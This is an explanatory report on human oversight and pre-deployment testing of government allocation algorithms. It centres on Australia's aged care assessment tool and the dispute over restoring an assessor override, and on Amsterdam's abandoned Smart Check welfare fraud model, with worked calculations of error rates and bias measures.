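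Peter Willcocks, a member of a government advisory panel on aged care, has compared the tool to Robodebt. Both systems stopped employees from correcting the computer. But the law requires the aged care tool's calculation, whereas Robodebt's was never legal.

The delegate is still the legal decision-maker. At the April hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the point of a delegate was if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an official at the department, replied, "The outcome of the algorithm is not the decision taken by the assessor." By her account, the decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. This check can catch a wrong answer, and one wrong answer can produce the wrong funding level, but it cannot help someone whose answers are correct and whose funding is still too low.

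### How often is the tool wrong?

The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. The other evidence is mostly complaints and requests for review.

HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that the tool had attracted hundreds of complaints by April 2026. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Many of these may be real mistakes, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because they don't come from a known number of assessments. Providers also have a financial interest in clients receiving more funding.

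The figures for review requests come from the April hearing and from Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*.

| Period | Requests for review | Finalised | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25, under the old system | 170 | Not reported | Not reported |
| November 2025 to about 1 April 2026 | About 800 | 181 | 24 |
| November 2025 to early June 2026 | 989 | 606 | 132 |

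Review requests arrived at about ten times the earlier monthly rate. Some of this rise might have happened even if the tool were as accurate as the old assessors, because an assessor who cannot correct a result may advise the person to request a review. Fewer than 1% of the people assessed also asked for a review, if the department kept up its 2024–25 pace of more than 200,000 assessments a year.

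Of the 606 finalised requests, applicants withdrew 215, and 102 had no legal standing. The department upheld 92 decisions and changed 132, or 59% of these 224. The reported outcomes do not account for the other 65 requests. As with disability appeals, neither the small number of requests nor the high success rate shows how many of the other decisions were wrong.

Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 clinical tests has an error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines the tests. That can happen, but errors in separate tests can also cancel out. The article's stronger argument is that no studies show how well the tool's results predict the services people receive or what happens to them afterwards.

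### The department's case

Greg Pugh, a senior official at the department, told the April hearing that "the old system wasn't working". Assessors had placed about 20% to 25% of people in the highest of the old funding levels, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. Some areas probably have frailer populations, but need alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion of unspent funding as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. This is weaker evidence, because people may also leave money unspent when they cannot find a carer.

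The department says that aged care funding is limited and that a standard method shares it more fairly. If one assessor routinely adds a level for everyone, people with stricter assessors get less or wait longer.

The department replied to the Ombudsman that it had revised the classification algorithm using 22,000 trial assessments from 2023 and 200,000 from 2024–25. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Liao reports evidence from another Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm itself before the launch. These accounts are compatible because the 2023 trial tested the questions and collected data for building the formula. The data may help the department write a reliable formula, but they do not show that someone at level 3 can manage on level 3 funding.

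### Parliament and the Ombudsman respond

In June 2026 the government announced a separate priority route for people with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that gradually paralyses the body, because the tool had repeatedly underrated how urgently they needed help. It also let delegates send assessments back to the assessor if they found errors. But it left human oversight out of a "rapid review" of how the tool sets priorities, according to The Weekly SOURCE (2026).

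On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with only Labor, the governing party, voting against it. The bill would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a reassessment if they think the algorithm made a mistake. Aged Care Insite says the new power covers cases where the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority. If staff can only raise results, overrides of funding levels will always increase spending and won't correct results that are too generous.

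The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said the bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and make people wait about five months longer. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these claims unsubstantiated. Rae instead promised to let delegates refer difficult cases to the head of the department, who could use discretion. He expected this to affect only a small number of people.

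The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, and the Ombudsman's report followed on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the system unreasonably, had not adequately explained to the public how answers led to results, and had not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions. The Ombudsman welcomed the information published on 6 October but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

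The Ombudsman wrote that without more openness the tool was a "technological black box". The official who wrote the October 2025 email had said that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. The official was describing a formula that experts could understand if they had it, but the Ombudsman was concerned that they did not have it.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower plan for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and a public report is due in the first half of 2027.

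A Senate committee went further in late November, recommending in its interim report that clinicians be able to override the algorithms (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 2026). The committee found that faulty scoring had delayed care and pushed people into hospitals or residential care too early (Yesil Science, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, 2026). The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) had also listed flaws in the tool among the things undermining the programme's aim of helping people stay at home. Yesil Science points out that an override would not repair the software that produced the wrong results.

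### What people notice and what they miss

Motor neurone disease shows why an override can help. A tool that starts from what someone can do today may underestimate the needs of a person who will lose those abilities within months. An assessor who knows the disease can foresee this decline at the first visit. The government wrote a special rule for the disease, but only after the scheme had been running for seven months, and the rule doesn't cover other illnesses that progress as fast.

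An override also lets staff act on facts the form omits, such as the woman's falls at night. Without one, an assessor may be tempted to record that she walks worse than she does so that the algorithm allots her the funding she needs. That hidden override would corrupt the data the department uses to revise the algorithm.

Frequent overrides of the same kind can also reveal a faulty rule. The department could not tell the April hearing how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's results. Its software prompts assessors for a reason whenever they use the remaining override function. According to the internal papers, the department planned to monitor overrides to deal with any that broke the new guidance, but it could use the same records to look for mistakes in its formula.

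One argument against overrides is that discretion is uneven, as Pugh described. It can favour people whose families argue well or whom the assessor likes. Staff can also be too ready to agree with a computer. This *automation bias* can lead them to follow an automated result despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the computer did not flag it. Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated it in 1999 with a simulated flying task, in which people with a reliable but imperfect automated aid missed problems that people using only the instruments noticed. But the bias is not universal. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc did not find that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. Allegheny's supervisors also often overrode their software.

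Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. It argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask because they are poor at telling which results are wrong. Requiring their approval can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe and letting the agency blame the employee who signed. Green does not want agencies to dispense with people, but argues that before using an algorithm, they should have to show that it suits the task and that their form of oversight works. He also argues that the public should be able to review and approve the plan.

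The Australian delegates are an extreme case, because they approve results they have no power to change. The department attributed bad results reported in the media to the information assessors had entered, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. That will sometimes be true, but if the formula is at fault, the department is blaming employees for a result they could not prevent. An override would give delegates power to match their responsibility, but it would not answer Green's objection if they then approved nearly everything.

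### Sixty errors corrected, forty added

Suppose an algorithm sets funding for 1,000 people and gets the amount wrong for 150 of them. Staff override 100 of the results, correcting 60 errors and replacing 40 correct amounts with wrong ones.

150 − 60 + 40 = 130 errors

The overrides reduced the error rate from 15% to 13%. Staff missed 90 of the original errors and made 40 mistaken overrides, which the agency cannot identify from its own records.

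These staff corrected 40% of the wrong results (60 of 150) and introduced errors into about 4.7% of the correct ones (40 of 850). If they did both at the same rates with other algorithms, the outcome would be very different.

| Algorithm's errors per 1,000 | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 45 | 75 |
| 150 | 60 | 40 | 130 |
| 300 | 120 | 33 | 213 |

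If the algorithm were wrong only 5% of the time, the same staff would make matters worse. Their overrides would do more good than harm only if the algorithm were wrong more than about 10.5% of the time. This is why the missing error rate matters so much in the Australian dispute. Rae and the senators who voted for the bill could agree about how good assessors are and still disagree about the override, because they disagree about how often the algorithm is wrong.

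The severity of the errors matters as well as their number. If most of the 60 corrections helped people who could not wash or eat without a carer, and most of the 40 mistakes gave someone one level too many, the overrides would be worth having even if the two numbers were equal. But the mistakes would still use up money. If each level is worth A$10,000 a year, 40 unnecessary increases cost A$400,000 a year, which could have paid for care for people still waiting.

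### Choosing a design

An agency has options between banning overrides and letting staff make them freely. This table compares several designs for the algorithm with 150 errors. The figures for the free override come from the example above, and the others are based on assumptions about how staff might behave.

| Design | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0 | 0 | 150 |
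| Free override | 60 | 40 | 130 |
| Override with written reasons | 50 | 20 | 120 |
| Second reviewer who approves most good overrides | 54 | 16 | 112 |
| Second reviewer who refuses nearly everything | 18 | 4 | 136 |

Letting staff override the algorithm freely is quick and cheap, but it could bring back the differences between assessors that led Australia to remove the override. Requiring a written reason discourages careless overrides, but also some good ones. An agency can reduce the pressure to agree with the computer by having assessors record the level they think is right before they see its result. This would also show how often they disagree with it, even where they cannot override it.

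A second reviewer can catch bad overrides if they look at the evidence and are free to agree or disagree. This takes time, and a delay is serious for someone who needs help getting out of bed. The agency could reserve the second review for large changes and pay for the assessor's recommended level of care in the meantime. In the table, the reviewer who refuses nearly everything is right about 18 of the 22 overrides they approve, but leaves more errors than letting staff override the algorithm without review. A department head with a limited budget has a reason to refuse most overrides.

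In the long run, the most useful design may be to log overrides and use them to revise the formula. Suppose 50 of the 150 errors concern people with fast-progressing illnesses, and staff corrected 25 of them. If the log leads the agency to fix the formula for this group, all 50 errors disappear, including the 25 that staff missed. If staff then correct 35 of the other 100 errors and still add 40, the total falls to 105. Some overrides are wrong and others may reflect favouritism, so the agency should not simply copy them into the formula. Clinicians who did not make the original decisions would need to reassess some of the people whose results staff changed and some whose results staff left alone.

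The route Australia plans to open in January looks most like a second reviewer. If it handles only a few exceptional cases, it may help those people but leave most wrong results in place. It could still improve the tool for others if the department recorded every request, including those it refused, and gave the records to the independent review in time for its report.

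## How can an allocator be tested before it operates at scale?

Australia expects the independent review of its aged care algorithm in the first half of 2027, more than a year after the tool began setting older people's funding. Amsterdam spent years building a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigating. In 2023, before any wider rollout, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and then it abandoned the project.

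No single test finds every kind of error. An agency can begin with cheap checks that affect nobody and run a live trial only if the allocator passes them.

| Step | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the rule for who gets what, and compare it with the law | An unlawful method | Mistakes in the code |
| 2. Calculate difficult cases by hand | Code that departs from the law, and rules that give absurd results | Cases nobody thought of |
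| 3. Replay cases that officials have already decided | Large, unexplained departures from current practice | Mistakes that the officials made too |
| 4. Let outsiders reproduce the results | Undisclosed steps and faulty data | An unjust rule that the software applies correctly |
| 5. Change one irrelevant fact at a time | Direct effects of nationality, sex or wording | Effects that work through proxies |
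| 6. Compare errors by group | Unequal burdens, including those caused by proxies | Gaps in groups too small to measure |
| 7. Infer the weights on need, gain and conduct | A priority rule that nobody wrote down | Whether the weights are right |
| 8. Shadow running, in which the allocator scores live cases but its results have no effect | Poor performance on current cases | How staff and claimants react to the results |
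| 9. Run a small live trial against current practice | Those reactions, and whether the allocator is an improvement | Rare errors and slow harms |
| 10. Set stop rules and prepare to undo harm | Trouble that the other steps missed, while few people are affected | Harm that nobody measures |

Robodebt would have failed at the first step, since government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. An agency has to repeat this step whenever the law changes. Australia's software for cancelling benefits matched the statute until parliament replaced "must" with "may".

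Whoever calculates test cases by hand should work from the statute, because if they work from the programmers' instructions they will repeat any mistake in them. A single test case, of a student who had worked full-time until December, would have exposed the flaw in Robodebt's formula. Other useful cases include people just below a cut-off, people with missing records, and people whose circumstances the form's designers did not foresee, such as the amputee whose assessor recorded no foot problems.

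Outsiders can reproduce results only if the agency cooperates. Amsterdam immediately handed over everything that journalists requested about Smart Check, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that privacy law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests on the real data and gave them the totals. The journalists had to trust these figures, and when the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results. Even so, the arrangement let outsiders check claims by the city that they could not otherwise have tested.

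Many agencies would struggle with much more basic checks. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), an outside audit of nine Dutch government algorithms, found that only three met its standards.

### Past decisions are a flawed answer key

An agency can test an allocator on thousands of old cases by counting how often it agrees with the officials who decided them, but this test can favor an allocator that repeats the officials' mistakes. If the officials wrongly approved or refused 10% of the applications, an allocator that copied all their mistakes would agree with them 100% of the time, while one that made no mistakes would agree only 90% of the time.

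Old records also contain little information about people whom officials never investigated. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the labels depended on subjective interpretation.

A blind expert panel can provide a better answer key. Several experienced officials judge the same files without seeing the original decision, the allocator's result or each other's answers. If each of three experts is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time:

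0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

A panel of experts does not help when its members share a prejudice or the file omits something important. But their disagreements show where the law or the evidence leaves room for judgment. If experienced officials give different answers on three files in ten, the agency should doubt any claim that its software is 95% accurate.

Random checks provide information that an agency's files lack. An agency that looks for fraud can investigate some people at random, including people with low risk scores, as Rotterdam did. An agency that allocates care can visit a random sample of people to find out whether they are falling or missing meals. Random fraud checks subject innocent people to investigation, so they should be no more intrusive than necessary.

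### Changing one fact at a time

In a *paired test*, an agency changes one fact that should not affect the result and checks whether the result changes, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's model. *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making*, an article from the Dutch statistics office CBS, quotes the researcher Helwegen as saying that the result must stay the same if, for example, a non-Western background is changed to a Western one.

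Paired tests take little effort and don't require knowing the correct decision. They also work on language models, but a model can give different answers to the same case, so the agency should run each version many times. One run of each can't show whether a different result came from the name or from chance. If a model gives a claimant the home in 90 of 100 runs under one name and 70 of 100 under another, the name almost certainly matters.

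A model can pass a paired test and still treat groups differently. Smart Check did not use nationality, so changing an applicant's nationality could not have changed the score. Yet its first version wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Some of the facts it used, such as the number of addresses on file, may have differed between the groups.

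Helwegen's method is meant to address this by estimating how a characteristic affects other facts about a person. Suppose migrants move house more often because landlords turn them down. A migrant who has had five addresses might have had two if they were Dutch, so a fair comparison would change both their background and their number of addresses. The method's weakness is that people can reasonably disagree about what causes what.

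### What does the model value?

Pairs of claimants can also reveal the weights a model gives to need, gain and conduct. Suppose an agency invents several hundred pairs of claimants with scores from 0 to 100 on each, and asks a language model which of the two should get a home. It then finds the weights that best predict the choices, using a statistical method called logistic regression:

t = a × difference in need + b × difference in gain + c × difference in conduct

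chance of choosing the first claimant = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Say the best fit is a = 0.04, b = 0.02 and c = 0.08. A point of conduct then counts for as much as two points of need or four points of gain. Amir, the claimant evicted over unpaid rent, has a need score of 90, a gain of 20 and a conduct score of 30. Carl, who lost his job when his employer closed, has 60, 20 and 65. Comparing Amir with Carl gives:

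t = 0.04 × 30 + 0.02 × 0 + 0.08 × (−35) = −1.6

This means the model would choose Amir only about 17% of the time. If conduct had no weight, t would be 1.2 and the model would choose him 77% of the time.

Few ministers or councillors would understand what c = 0.08 means. The agency could instead tell them that the system would usually house Carl rather than Amir because Amir has unpaid debts, even though Amir is much worse off and both would gain equally. They can then accept or reject that choice, which they will have to defend in public. If they reject it, the agency can change the instructions or remove the information about debts, and repeat the test.

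This formula assumes that the model trades off the three scores at fixed rates. That assumption fails if the model rejects everyone below a certain conduct score, or if it ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. The agency should therefore leave some pairs out when estimating the weights, then check how well the weights predict the model's choices in those pairs. If they predict badly, the agency does not know what rule the model follows and has a good reason not to use the model. Officials could take the same test, since nobody has approved their weights either.

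### What 300 correct decisions prove

Suppose an agency checks 300 random decisions against a reliable answer key and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The true error rate could therefore be almost 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same rate. If the system then made a million decisions, about 10,000 could be wrong.

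| Random cases checked, no errors found | Error rate could still be | Wrong decisions in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Three errors in 300 cases would raise the plausible maximum to about 2.6%.

The calculation works only for a random sample. Three hundred cases that the developers picked show very little about the rest. The figure is also an average for all claimants. If 2% of claimants have a rare illness, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them. Six correct decisions are consistent with an error rate of up to 39% for that group, so the agency would have to deliberately sample more claimants with the illness. It also has to repeat the test if it changes the model, because the 300 decisions came from the old one.

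An agency needs to know roughly how many errors its allocator makes, how bad they are, and whether officials make more, but it doesn't need to show that the allocator makes none.

### How Amsterdam tried to build a fair model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the person's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would do the caseworker's initial check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. It projected savings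 of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The city was far more careful than Rotterdam. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how each input affects a score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including past benefits and assets, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model.

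Employees were supposed to make every decision about a flagged application. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, explains that one employee would check whether the application really needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. Staff were trained not to trust the model too much. The city also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights. Its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

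Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others that advised the city on welfare, opposed Smart Check. City staff presented the project to the council in late 2021 and met with it twice more. The council's objections led the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everyone's data was "disproportionate". The council also objected to the lack of democratic control, according to openresearch.amsterdam, a site that publishes the city's research.

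Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were afraid of another scandal. He may be right, but the members' argument about proportion did not depend on how well the model worked. Better safeguards probably would not have reassured them either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports research in which even a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not overcome their basic rejection of it.

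### The bias and the correction

The city first ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The first results, in May 2022, showed that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women.

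Whether a model looks biased depends partly on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated several for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

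Non-Dutch applicants did worse by the first three measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. As in Allegheny County, the city could not equalise all these measures at once while the underlying rates differed. It chose to equalise the second, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city then *reweighted* the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose the records contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants.

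| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, needed investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, did not | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, needed investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, did not | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Before reweighting, 60% of the non-Western cases needed investigating, compared with 40% of the Western ones. Reweighting makes the two rates equal, so the model is less likely to treat facts associated with migrants as warning signs. The method would remove the gap whether caseworkers had been prejudiced or non-Western applicants really had made more mistakes.

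On the old applications, the correction made the city's chosen measure almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch people, and between full-time parents and others. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

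Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a correction for migrants as a whole might leave migrant women, or those in certain neighbourhoods, worse off. A trial of 1,600 people could hardly have settled this, because dividing them by sex, citizenship, parenthood and three age bands makes 24 groups averaging about 67 people each.

### The live trial

The city ran Smart Check on incoming applications in the spring and summer of 2023, though sources disagree about the exact months. City council members learned of the project only that March.

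Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others.

The model produced the extra flags because more than half of its training cases needed investigating, a far higher share than among real applications. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off could easily have fixed this. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it could have been chance. Suppose the city scored 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Women would have been wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The city would have needed more than 6,000 applications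 to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

Another possibility is that the answer key was biased. Both the model and the caseworkers appeared to flag too many women and Dutch nationals. If investigators were quicker to clear people in these groups, the model and the caseworkers would both look biased against them. This is speculation, but a blind panel could have tested it.

Accounts of the trial conflict in two ways. Pulitzer Center says that a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process, which left nothing to compare it with. The register describes staff checking applications after the model had labelled them, which may explain the confusion, because this is human review but not an independent comparison. The city's evaluation, as openresearch.amsterdam summarises it, was also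 more favourable. It found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the test for bias was inconclusive.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023. The city had required that Smart Check not discriminate, and it could not be sure that the system met this requirement. De Koning wanted another 12 months of testing, which might have supplied most of the applications needed to measure the gap. In April 2024, the city council accepted the decision. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

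### Did testing work, or is fair fraud scoring impossible?

On a favourable reading, Amsterdam learned cheaply that its model was not good enough. It spent roughly €535,000 and stopped after 1,600 applications, whereas Robodebt cost Australia's government more than A$2.4 billion. The live trial was essential because the model had looked fair and accurate on old applications.

De Zwart and others drew the opposite lesson, because the city had used every recommended safeguard and the result was still biased. Amnesty International (2023) argues that experience shows it is almost impossible to develop algorithms free of bias or discrimination. Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, largely agrees and points out that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. If so, a test can't find discrimination until someone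 has suffered it. Still, Weerts found it hard to say whether governments should stop using such models altogether.

The evidence from Smart Check does not show that fair fraud scoring is impossible, because Smart Check was only one model, with a badly chosen cut-off and a poor set of past cases. In CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, a researcher who worked on fair algorithms in consultation with Amsterdam said that fairness formulas do not always work, and that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the original data. The city could have collected better data through random checks.

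No system can meet a demand for certainty that it does not discriminate, because no finite trial can prove that a gap between groups is zero. Caseworkers would fail the same test. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected that the city had returned to a process its own analysis had found biased. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but postponed it several times.

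Stopping was still reasonable if Lighthouse Reports is right that the model was no better than caseworkers at finding problems, because then it had no benefit to justify the risk. The decision is harder to defend if the city's more favourable evaluation is right, and a longer period of shadow running might then have been better. De Zwart suggested using such a model instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. If it wrongly flagged someone, that person would receive an unnecessary letter.

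### Stop rules and repairs

In a better trial, the agency would randomly assign some applications to the model and others to caseworkers, as the Colorado researchers did with their child-welfare tool. A panel would then judge a sample of decisions from both groups without knowing which were the model's. The agency should also test the exact version it plans to use, which Australia did not do in its 2023 aged care trial.

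The agency should write its rules for stopping the trial before it sees any results. It might suspend the trial if the model flags more than 10% of applications when caseworkers flag 7%, or if anyone loses a payment because of a score alone. A rule about bias should specify the measure, the largest acceptable gap and the number of cases needed to judge it. Otherwise, officials who like the model and its opponents can each choose whichever measure supports their view.

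Testing many groups produces false alarms. Lighthouse Reports compared results for eight characteristics. If an agency ran eight independent tests on a perfectly fair model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would signal bias about a third of the time:

1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34

The agency can require stronger evidence for each gap, or treat the first alarm as a reason to pause and collect more cases. Pausing is easy when caseworkers can take over the next day, but much harder once the agency has dismissed them. Until the trial is over, the agency should keep enough staff to return to the old process.

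To undo harm, an agency needs to know whom it harmed, so it should record each person's data, the model version, the score and what staff did because of it. If it later finds an error, it can contact everyone affected and restore their payments before sorting out the details. The agency should also remove wrong flags from its files, or they may end up in the training data for the next model.

### What the law requires

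The EU's AI Act will require developers to test high-risk benefit systems against measures set in advance before selling them or putting them into use. *Article 27* of the Act, published online by the European Commission, separately requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they start using it. The assessment covers who could be harmed, how people will supervise the system, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong, but it does not have to include a live trial.

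None of these duties is in force in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities' existing systems have until 2 August 2030 unless their design changes significantly. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

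The 2026 regulation also lets agencies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards to look for bias. This removes an obstacle to comparing errors by group, but the regulation does not require agencies to do so.

Australia's planned framework for automated decisions is not in force either. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making already requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment and test for bias before they use a system. It does not bind the provinces, which run most of Canada's social assistance. In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it. Since April 2026, agencies have had to stop using systems that do not comply, unless they grant a waiver. The memorandum does not bind the states, which run Medicaid and unemployment insurance.

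### Who can refuse?

Under most of these rules, the agency that wants the system also decides whether it is good enough. A European agency will have to send its rights assessment to a regulator, but will not need the regulator's approval to start. In the United States, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive the testing requirement. Canada, however, requires approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, for the systems with the greatest potential impact. The Dutch state commission on discrimination has proposed a central regulator, which would give the first decision to someone outside the agency.

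In Amsterdam, Groot Wassink could stop Smart Check and had to answer to an elected council, while the Participation Council could only give advice. The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, after an evaluation found that the arrangement was not working properly (City of Amsterdam, 2024).

The power to reject a system is of little use to someone who doesn't know what is wrong with it. Australia's Cabinet could have rejected Robodebt, but the paper it received did not mention income averaging. Whoever decides whether to approve a system should get all the test results, including failures, directly from the people who ran the tests.
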